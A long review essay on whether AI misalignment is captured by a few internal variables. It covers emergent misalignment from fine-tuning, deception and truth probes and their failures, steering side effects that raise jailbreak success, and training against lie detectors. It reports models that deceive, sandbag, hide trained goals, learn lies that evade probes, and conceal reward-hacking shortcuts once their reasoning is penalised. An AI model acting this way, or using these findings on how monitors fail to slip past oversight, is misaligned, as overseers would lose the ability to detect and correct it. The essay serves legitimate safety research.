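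*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) attributes the broad effects to overlap between features. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular, and training that strengthens one feature also strengthens features with similar directions. In several models, features tied to data that causes misalignment were closer to harmful features than features tied to other data were. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random did.

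This account gives less reason to expect misalignment to be a single variable. Different training data would strengthen different neighbouring features, so misalignment would look like one variable only if most bad data lay near the same harmful features.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and found several "misaligned persona" features. A toxic persona feature controlled emergent misalignment most strongly, and its activity predicted whether a model would be misaligned. But the kind of misbehaviour also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained on incorrect advice recommended harmful things.

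Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore alignment, which again suggests that a small change separates the aligned and misaligned states. Some misalignment may remain, though, because other researchers have found that after some remedies, models pass the usual tests but still misbehave when the context resembles their bad training data.

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets also changes a model's parameters in similar directions, and that models with parameters halfway between those of two misaligned models remain coherent and broadly misaligned.

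### Eight behaviours behind one score

These results are hard to compare because the studies use different data and training methods, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) points out. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore used one procedure to fine-tune eight open models on each of 13 datasets, for 104 fine-tunes in total. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items and scores eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It leaves out test items on the same subject as the training data.

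If a model showed a behaviour at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, the benchmark measures the shift as

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

A shift of 1 means that the behaviour has become as common as it could be, so a small rise in an already common behaviour produces a large shift. Gemma 4 31B's deception rate started at 70%, and an average rise of 12 percentage points gave it a shift of more than 0.4. Averaged over all behaviours, the bad datasets produced a shift of 0.233, while matching datasets with good answers produced −0.023, so the bad answers almost certainly caused the shift.

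Most earlier studies ask each model a few standard questions and give it a single score, the share of its answers that a judge considers misaligned. Domingues and colleagues found that the score from eight such questions correlated at 0.84 with the average shift, so it measures the overall amount of misalignment fairly well. It is much worse at showing which behaviours have changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what measurement noise would produce. Models fine-tuned on incorrect mathematics scored zero on the standard questions, but their deception shift averaged 0.31.

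How many variables would describe all eight behaviours? Domingues and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the shifts and calculated an *effective dimensionality*. If *p*₁ to *p*₈ are the components' shares of the variance, it equals

$$\frac{1}{p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots+p_8^2}.$$

The effective dimensionality was 1.63, on a scale where 1 means a single component has all the variance and 8 means eight components have equal shares. One component, which raised all eight behaviours together, accounted for 77.5% of the variance. Another that mostly reflected deception accounted for 9.8%, one that mostly reflected weapons for 4.1%, and the rest for small amounts.

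That number probably makes misalignment look simpler than it is. Before calculating it, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average shifts across models. If incorrect mathematics made every model more deceptive and insecure code made every model more discriminatory, each by a fixed amount, the subtraction would remove both effects, even though they are different kinds of misalignment. The remaining variation is mostly between models, and some models hardly change whatever the data. Each model's average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, and differences that large would produce a strong common component by themselves.

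However, some of the apparent independence of deception and weapons could be due to poor measurement, because the benchmark's judge models agreed least with a human reviewer on those two behaviours.

### Shared parts and partial repairs

Fine-tunes that share a direction may still compute it in different ways. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations along the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads they tested ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes.

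They then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with those from the original model. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
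| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads contribute to misalignment but don't account for all of it, since more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained. The rates come from only nine prompts. All three fine-tunes also started from the same model, so other models may not have corresponding heads.

Zhang and colleagues measured everything that fine-tuning changed in how a model represents prompts, including changes unrelated to harm. They recorded each prompt's activations before and after fine-tuning, found the main components of the changes on training prompts, and used those components to reconstruct the changes on test prompts. With 128 components, the reconstructions had cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real changes, so they captured about 49–81% of each change's squared length (the square of the cosine similarity).

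The changes on the two sets of prompts were therefore related, but describing them took far more than a few numbers. This is consistent with the experiments in which removing one direction nearly eliminated misalignment, because a change can span many directions and still affect a given behaviour through only one or two of them.

Steering offers a more direct test of whether different kinds of misalignment occur together. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found an honesty direction in Llama 3.3 70B by training a classifier on its honest and dishonest answers. Two of their methods change a token's activations only if the classifier labels them dishonest. One moves them to a fixed honest value. The other reflects them across the classifier's boundary, so the tokens rated most dishonest move furthest.

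They applied these methods to a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Fine-tuning had lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2% and raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Moving tokens to a fixed value raised honesty to 79.4% but left 24.2% of answers misaligned. Reflecting them raised honesty to 74.6% and left 20.8% misaligned. Both methods made the model much more honest than the original without fully restoring its alignment, so honesty and general alignment are not the same variable, and a model can be honest about wanting to harm people.

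Herbster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, because the direction they had found in the original model still worked in the misaligned one. This shows only that the old direction kept enough of its effect to work. If the true direction had rotated by 60°, half of any push along the old direction would still have acted along the new one.

Steering towards honesty also lowered Llama's score on a standard test of knowledge. The score fell from 82.2% to 65.8% with the fixed-value method, which altered many harmless tokens, but only to 78.9% with reflection.

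### One variable, a few, or many?

Current evidence suggests that emergent misalignment varies along a few directions. One variable, overall severity, accounts for much of the difference between fine-tuned models. There must be others, because deception is partly independent of severity, honesty can recover while other misbehaviour continues, and the training data influences what kind of harm a model does. Nobody has reliably counted these other variables. EMERGE measures eight behaviours, so it could find at most eight variables in total.

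The case that misalignment in general varies along a few directions is much weaker. Nearly all these experiments train models on openly bad examples, and Soligo and colleagues describe the results as stereotypically "evil" responses. The shared direction may represent a stock villain that models learned in pre-training. A model that politely pursued the wrong goal, or hid its mistakes to please its user, might not resemble that villain. Until researchers find the same directions in such models, it is safer to treat "misalignment" as a label for many different problems.

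How much an overseer needs to know about a model's misalignment depends on how it can respond. A developer who would discard any misaligned fine-tune only has to decide whether to keep it. A measure of severity would catch the worst cases, though the standard questions would have missed the deception caused by training on incorrect mathematics. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to know what is wrong with it. Correcting the financial fine-tune as if dishonesty were its only problem left more than a fifth of its answers misaligned.

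## How can one test whether a few variables are enough?

A variable can be real, like honesty in the financial fine-tune, and still not be enough. Four kinds of test can reveal this before a developer relies on the variable.

| Test | What a researcher checks | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether the rest of the model's state improves predictions of the outcome | The variable leaves out something relevant |
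| Intervention | Whether moving the variable moves the behaviour, and little else | The variable is a by-product, or moving it has side effects |
| Transfer | Whether the variable still works on new tasks, languages and models | The variable tracks something that merely accompanied the outcome in the original data |
| Rare cases | Whether the variable works in situations too rare to appear in a sample | Good average accuracy hides dangerous exceptions |

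The prediction test comes straight from the definition of sufficiency. Let **h** be the model's activations, *z* the variables computed from them, and *y* the outcome. The information that the rest of the activations adds is

$$I(y;\mathbf h\mid z)=H(y\mid z)-H(y\mid \mathbf h),$$

where *H* is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. It is zero exactly when *z* is sufficient, as far as the activations go. To estimate it, a researcher trains one predictor on *z* and a larger one on **h**. If the first leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty and the second leaves 0.2, the rest of the activations add about 0.3 bits, and a better predictor might find more. If the larger predictor does no better, it may simply have missed something, as a linear predictor would in the parity example. The committor test in molecular dynamics checks for the same property by holding the variable fixed and seeing whether the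 outcome's probability still varies.

A variable's accuracy doesn't show whether it is sufficient. A variable that predicted with 99% accuracy whether a model was lying would fail the test if something else in the activations predicted the remaining 1% of cases. If the model chose purely at random whether to lie, no variable could predict when it lied, so even a useless variable would be sufficient.

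### Reading deception off the activations

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) developed one of the best-known probes for deception. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". They trained a logistic regression to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the statements stop early so that the probe can't learn from whether they turn out to be true.

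A common score for such probes is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included models hiding insider trading. On a role-playing test, it caught 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the alarm threshold using readings from individual tokens, although the probe scores a reply by its average reading. With the threshold set on averages, the probe detected 73.2% of lies. The probe's direction was the same in both cases, so much of a probe's apparent quality can depend on the choice of threshold.

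A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at low false-alarm rates. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests AI agents that use tools under pressure, a probe for falsified work had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsified work when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of ordinary turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. Even at the 2% rate, about a third of innocent 20-turn runs would set off at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent.

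This probe also read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as GLM replayed a transcript of what another model, Gemini, had done. It therefore detected that GLM represented the transcript as false, which is useful but is only weak evidence about whether Gemini represented its own statements as false.

### Is truth a single direction?

Many deception probes build on earlier work on how models represent truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes evidence that one plane can separate true statements from false ones on subjects as different as arithmetic and capital cities.

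Negation complicates this. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction tied to *polarity*, or whether a statement contains a "not". Suppose a toy model has these activations:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Without "not"** | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| **With "not"** | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

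A researcher who used only statements without "not" would get a difference in means of (2, 4), and therefore a probe direction proportional to (1, 2). True statements with "not" would then score 1 − 4 = −3 and false ones 3, so the probe would misclassify all of them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in layers 4 to 10 of a real model, where probes trained on statements without "not" had an AUROC near zero on negated ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both. The toy model would behave the same way if its second coordinate shrank from 2 to 0.5 in later layers.

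Although truth takes up two dimensions in the toy model, one number is enough to read it. A researcher who trained on both kinds of statement would get a difference in means of (2, 0). The first coordinate alone classifies all four cases correctly, so an adequate variable existed, but the original training data had obscured it.

That may explain some of the disagreement about truth directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly pointed in different directions and transferred only when their directions were similar. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on a broad knowledge test than probes trained on the test's own questions.

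*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) fits both results. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes for five types of truth worked well on one another's data but failed to detect sycophantic lies or lies told in a setting that reverses the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on lies from that setting had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on the five types of truth. A single probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. So a general direction existed, but training on one type of lie didn't reliably find it.

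A single direction isn't always enough. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compares a full linear probe with a single truth axis in small models, which amounts to a prediction test. The full probe's advantage grew with the share of facts that the model couldn't produce itself.

Some researchers count the directions by removing them. *Caught in the Act* (2025) trains a linear classifier to recognise deceptive arguments, removes its direction from the activations, and repeats. This can exaggerate how many variables an overseer needs. If a researcher instead removes the difference between the average activations for deceptive and non-deceptive arguments, the averages become equal. After that single removal, no logistic regression can do better on those data than giving every example the same probability, even if the other procedure takes 20 rounds to reach the same point.

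### When a probe has learned something else

To test how much deception probes depend on their training data, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layer and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the layer explained 2.7%.

Across ten test datasets, the usual instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best general-purpose alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That figure is an upper bound because the choice was based on the test results, but experiments with synthetic data suggest that developers could get close to it if they knew in advance what type of deception to expect.

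The standard probe did worst on a test that pressured models to contradict facts they knew, where its AUROC of 0.374 was worse than guessing. But when Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on the same kind of data as each test, nine of the ten had an AUROC of at least 0.993. A linear probe could therefore separate lies from honest replies in almost every dataset, but it seemed to need separate training for each one.

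A probe may also learn the wrong concept. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters such as a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. They compared the characters' false answers with the default assistant's truthful ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated the two sets well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so the probes could have been detecting the prompt.

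When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of Cooney and colleagues' probe, which reads a model's activations while it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

Many probes seem to confuse truth with obedience. In one test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", wrong but in the right format. On tests like this, every earlier probe but one did worse than chance, and the exception ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests. The confusion is understandable, because models normally learn that they should tell the truth, so truth and obedience go together in most training data.

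Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by adding examples in which the prompt told the model to answer falsely. Their new probe scored an AUROC of 0.976 on the character test and passed perfectly on the three tests of confounding concepts, which its training data was designed to help it pass. The probe was still linear, so better data improved it without adding complexity. But there are probably other confounders. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 on the character test.

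### From instructed lies to trained ones

The lies that matter most to an overseer are those nobody told the model to tell. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* warns that activation monitors trained on synthetic examples may not work on a model's own outputs. Cooney and colleagues studied one version of this problem by training 13 models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. One model, for example, treated the user as female, using feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but said it did not know the user's gender.

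They tested three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning, including two activation probes. The detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that prompts had asked for, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The AUROC of both activation probes fell less, to 0.75. The probes still ranked lies above honest replies much of the time, but the threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer suited the new models. An overseer could adjust the threshold using confirmed lies from the new model, but would rarely have any.

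Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results by training on more varied data. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations in 28 groups. Half contain a statement the model should know is false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. They tested the probes on AI agents with secret instructions to carry out a second task alongside their normal work. After each step, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's readings for the answers "Yes" and "No".

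On two benchmarks of this kind, their best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly ahead of the best monitors that read the agents' actions (0.977 and 0.976). At a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on a large language model. Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data. The probes transferred well to a setting far from the simple conversations they were trained on, although these agents had instructions to misbehave.

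The same approach had mixed success with hidden goals. On five of eight models trained to conceal a goal, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997. But asking the model if it had been truthful and comparing how likely it was to answer "Yes" or "No" worked about as well. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

The probes did worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had that goal, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right. Cooney and colleagues also found little evidence that earlier models trained to lie believed the opposite of what they said. But if researchers treat every miss as a labelling error, no miss can count against the probe, so they need evidence of a model's beliefs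 that doesn't come from the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of these denials with 2% false alarms. With free users, whom the model treated normally, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The model may have represented the denials as true in that context, but an auditor who talked to it as a free user would have failed to detect its goal of promoting Bird Labs.

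A perfect lie detector would also miss harmful models that aren't lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes had detection rates of 96% to 100% for a model that hid its harmful aims. The probes miss a "fanatic" that considers its harmful behaviour right, because it has no reason to hide it.

The transfer test also covers languages and models. As the work on refusal showed, probes for harmful requests can fail in languages with little training data. Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe for every model, as did Hollinsworth and colleagues. In these studies the method rather than the probes transferred from model to model, so developers would have to repeat at least some of the tests for each new model they released.

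### Side effects of steering

The intervention test requires that moving a variable changes the intended behaviour and little else. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models towards or away from willingness to accept correction, power-seeking and self-awareness. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded, mostly with the help of jailbreaks. All three models became easier to misuse, although none of the steering vectors was meant to affect this. The figures are average success rates, in per cent.

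| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Steering | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Steering, without the known refusal direction | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Steering, without a learned direction | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

This resembles spillover, in which a controller disturbs parts of a system that its designer left out. Some cases are also much worse than the averages. For one combination of behaviour and attack, steering Llama raised the success rate to 51.2%, while the worst rate without steering was 4.7%.

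Removing the usual refusal direction from the steering vectors helped only a little, so the drop in refusals does not seem to come mainly from the vectors pointing partly against that direction. Li and Kasneci therefore searched for a better direction to remove, then stretched the corrected vector back to its original length. They chose the direction so that the steered model would refuse harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered one, while keeping the intended effect of steering and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests.

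On average, the corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect, depending on the model. They also worked against three attacks that Li and Kasneci had not used in the search. In one experiment, removing two, four or eight directions gave no better balance of benefits and drawbacks than removing one. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from one direction, but not the one earlier research would have suggested.

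Li and Kasneci conclude that a steering vector's harmful part is separable from its useful part, but the results suggest that the corrected vectors do more than remove the harmful part. On both Qwen models, these vectors made attacks less successful than no steering at all, whereas removing only the harmful part would have returned the success rate to its original level. The corrected vectors must also push the models towards refusal, which the search rewarded.

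The search constrained only what Li and Kasneci specified. In one experiment, they removed the limits on the steering effect and on false refusals, and refusals of harmless requests rose by about 50 percentage points. If steering had also made the model worse at arithmetic, the search would not have corrected that. Passing an intervention test is therefore informative only about the side effects that researchers chose to check.

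### Does finding structure give control?

Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Order Is Not Control* that researchers often treat a regular pattern inside a model as if it gave them control. They say that a direction, a probe or a predictable response to a prompt is only a candidate for control. An action counts as control only if it is chosen in advance and makes the desired outcome more common than doing nothing would under the same conditions. It must also take limited effort, avoid producing more harmful, evasive or badly formatted answers, and leave alone answers that were already good.

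They first tested whether they could predict how an intervention would change language models' outputs. They described each output with several numbers and predicted whether each number would go up, go down or stay the same. These predictions were right 72.8% to 73.7% of the time, only about five percentage points better than the 68.0% achieved by always guessing each number's most common change.

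Choosing a good action was much harder. The researchers tried every available action in 504 cases. A rule that chose an action in advance raised the average quality score from −0.040 to −0.025, whereas picking the action that worked best in each case would have raised it to 0.669. In a separate experiment, some action would have helped in 104 new cases, but the selection rule helped in none of them.

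These results illustrate the difference between prediction and control, but they are weak evidence that control cannot be achieved. The hindsight score is probably inflated, because the best of several noisy results looks good even when the actions are equally effective. The rule that missed all 104 opportunities never intervened in any of 516 cases, so it was too cautious, and a different rule might have done better.

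The paper's language-model experiments also changed prompts or compared fine-tuned models without editing activations, so they don't test whether steering along a direction works. Its data from mice, worms and zebrafish show that animals' responses are somewhat predictable too, but they add little to the case about language models. Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiments come closer to meeting the criterion, since removing one direction greatly changed refusal with few side effects.

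The criterion is sensible, and one experiment supports it well. Adding carefully chosen instructions to prompts gave a quality score of 0.91. Allowing more intervention lowered the score to 0.49, and always using stronger instructions lowered it to 0.32. An overseer who found that a small intervention helped would therefore be wrong to assume that a larger one would help more.

### What a direction leaves out

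A simple variable can need more than one direction to represent it. If a model arranged the seven days of the week evenly around a unit circle, it would need two coordinates to represent the day. Tuesday and Sunday would both have the value 0.62 along the direction that points to Monday, so no threshold on that value could tell them apart.

Suppose that harmless prompts cluster around a central point and harmful ones form a ring around them. As in the parity example, difference in means gives no direction. But a single number, the distance from the centre, separates the two groups perfectly. An overseer could still rely on one variable, but would need a non-linear probe to compute it.

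A researcher can test for such features by comparing probes of increasing complexity on the same data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) sets out such a comparison for deception, with linear probes, probes restricted to truth and polarity, and non-linear probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that more complex probes were better at detecting sabotage by Kimi K3, a very large model. Linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89, small neural networks that read the same activations reached 0.94, and probes that combined many layers and tokens reached 0.98. This means the linear probes wrongly ranked 11% of pairs of sabotage and non-sabotage examples, compared with 2% for the best probes. On the other large models, the AUROCs of all the designs were within 0.05 of one another, so linear probes were at less of a disadvantage.

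Sparse autoencoders have a related problem, because they never rebuild a model's activations perfectly:

$$\mathbf h=\hat{\mathbf h}+\mathbf e.$$

Here **ĥ** is the rebuilt version and **e** is the error. Researchers usually report the error's share of the variance. In a 4,000-dimensional stream, each direction holds only 0.025% of the variance on average, so an error of 10% contains as much variance as 400 average directions. A safety-relevant feature that is rarely active could have far less variance than one average direction, so even a small error could contain it.

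The share of variance therefore can't show whether the missing part matters. A researcher could check by running the model with **ĥ** in place of **h** and seeing whether its behaviour changes, or by testing whether **e** improves predictions of harmful outputs. The same applies to other summaries that leave out much of the variance, such as the persona components.

### Failures too rare to sample

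Testing can also miss a failure because it never comes up. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. If a model passes 10,000 trials without a failure, then at 95% confidence its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A service with a million conversations a day could have up to 300 failures a day at that rate. To bring the limit down to one in a million, a developer would need three million trials without a failure.

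Only harmful cases count as trials when measuring how often a monitor misses harmful behaviour. Suppose a developer tests a probe on 10,000 conversations, 100 of which contain lies, and the probe catches them all. It could still miss up to 3% of lies. The 9,900 honest conversations help measure only false alarms.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 50 scenarios provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent trials. Someone looking for a weakness also chooses prompts deliberately, not at random. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain 12-word phrase, random testing will almost never find the problem, but the person who planted the phrase can trigger it every time.

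Inspecting the model's parameters may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a trigger that no efficient procedure can detect.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is trying to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without first having to observe an example. Suppose one unit in a network switches on harmful behaviour only when 30 independent yes-or-no inputs are all "yes", and each is "yes" half the time. That happens in about one case in a billion, so 10,000 random tests would almost certainly miss it. But someone who read the unit's weights and threshold could calculate the rate as 1/2³⁰.

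Real networks are much harder, because each unit's inputs depend on one another. ARC's approach is to describe the distribution of the inputs mathematically and calculate how each layer changes it. For simple networks with random weights and bell-curve inputs, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling.

A trained network isn't random, however, and its structure makes these estimates go wrong. ARC hopes to record that structure as training creates it, partly because most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a finished program so thoroughly that its code would reveal nothing beyond what it does. But ARC has so far spent little time on realistic inputs or on defining which outcomes count as good, and the researcher who describes the plan says the group doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using structure to improve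 estimates.

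## Do the variables stay informative when models are trained against them?

Suppose a probe for honesty passes all these tests, and the developer then starts to reward the model for good readings. Training now aims at the probe's score, *S*. The essential variable is the model's true honesty, *H*, and the two differ by an error, *E*:

$$S=H+E.$$

The error covers everything other than honesty that moves the score, such as a cautious tone. Suppose that *H* and *E* are independent across a model's possible replies, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If training favours high-scoring replies, it favours honest ones and ones with a large error equally, because the score can't tell them apart. Among replies with a given score,

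$$\text{average }H=\frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_E^2}\,S=\frac{S}{2}.$$

The top 1% of replies score about 3.8 on average, of which 1.9 is honesty and 1.9 is error. Selection made the replies more honest, but only half of the gain in score comes from honesty. If the error's variance were a quarter of honesty's, honesty would account for 80% of the gain.

The problem can be worse when errors don't follow a bell curve. Suppose the error is zero for 999 replies in 1,000, and the remaining one contains an odd phrase that adds 10 to its score. In ordinary use, the score has a correlation of 0.95 with honesty. Choosing the top tenth of replies also works well, because only 1% of them contain the phrase. But almost all of the top thousandth contain it, and their average honesty is zero. A probe can therefore predict honesty well and withstand mild selection, yet fail completely under strong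 selection.

Reinforcement learning can select very strongly, because a model tries many replies and training makes whatever earned a high reward more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. Honesty can also rise only so far, so if it can rise by at most 2 points and the honesty score rises by 10, at least 8 points of the gain are error.

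### Lie detectors in training

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether this happens with a real probe. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one conversation, an assistant knows that its app has recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks if anything unusual has happened, one reply admits the incident and the other denies it.

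The experiment imitates a developer with cheap reviewers, who prefer the lies because they don't notice them, and expensive reviewers, who recognise and reject them. The developer pays for expensive reviews of 5% of the conversations and uses them to train a linear probe on the model's activations. The developer runs the probe on the remaining conversations and sends any reply it flags to an expensive reviewer. Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers' choices by assigning 2 points to a lie that the probe misses, 1 to a truthful reply, and −1 to a lie that the probe catches.

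An undetected lie still scores the most, so the scheme never removes the incentive to deceive. But if the probe catches a fraction *t* of ordinary lies, a model that lied indiscriminately would average 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t* points, which is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever *t* is above one third. So a fairly poor detector would make honesty score better than lying if the model couldn't choose which lies to tell.

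Cundy and Gleave trained models in two ways. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question and learns from the scores a second model gives them. That second model was trained on the reviewers' choices. In DPO, the model learns from the fixed pairs of replies without writing its own. The table shows three of the resulting models.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught before training | Replies that were lies after training |
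|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the trained models' rate of lying jumped above 85% of replies once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. Lying indiscriminately against a detector that catches 70% of lies would earn −0.1 points on average, so these models must have learned which lies get through. They evaded the detector used in training almost every time. With DPO, the rate of lying rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a model that never tries out its own replies during training gets too little feedback to tailor its lies to the detector.

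The outcome also depended on how far the model could move from its starting point. Both methods include a penalty for departing from a reference model's output probabilities. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the rate of lying close to zero. With a weak penalty, around 90% of replies were lies that the detector missed. At the weakest setting, every reply followed the same stilted template, much as the odd phrase dominated the top scores in the toy example. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty made much less difference.

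Training can therefore teach a model to defeat an activation monitor. In this experiment, though, the detector always read the *original* model's activations as that model processed the trained model's replies. The trained model could pass only by writing lies that the detector classed as honest. If the detector had read the activations of the model in training, that model might also have passed by changing how it represented its own lies.

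The evidence comes from one dataset and from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size. They expect larger models to make detectors more accurate, but also to learn from fewer successful lies. They also doubt that developers of the largest models can use a strong penalty for departing from the original model, since recent training methods use ever weaker ones. The 70% threshold may therefore not apply to frontier models.

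### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without doing the task properly. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

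*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. During it, solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones among them roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. An overseer who only counted words about shortcuts would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though it had grown.

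In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the model to take more of them. The model may have learned to do that simply because shortcuts got good grades.

This result concerns text. A probe on a model's activations should be harder to defeat through training than a text monitor if it detects a computation that the model's action depends on, because the model can act on a thought without writing it down but can't act without that computation. But some directions that a probe can detect are only by-products, and penalising the probe's output could remove them without changing the behaviour. Before trusting a probe that a model is trained against, a developer should therefore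 check that steering along the probe's direction changes the behaviour.

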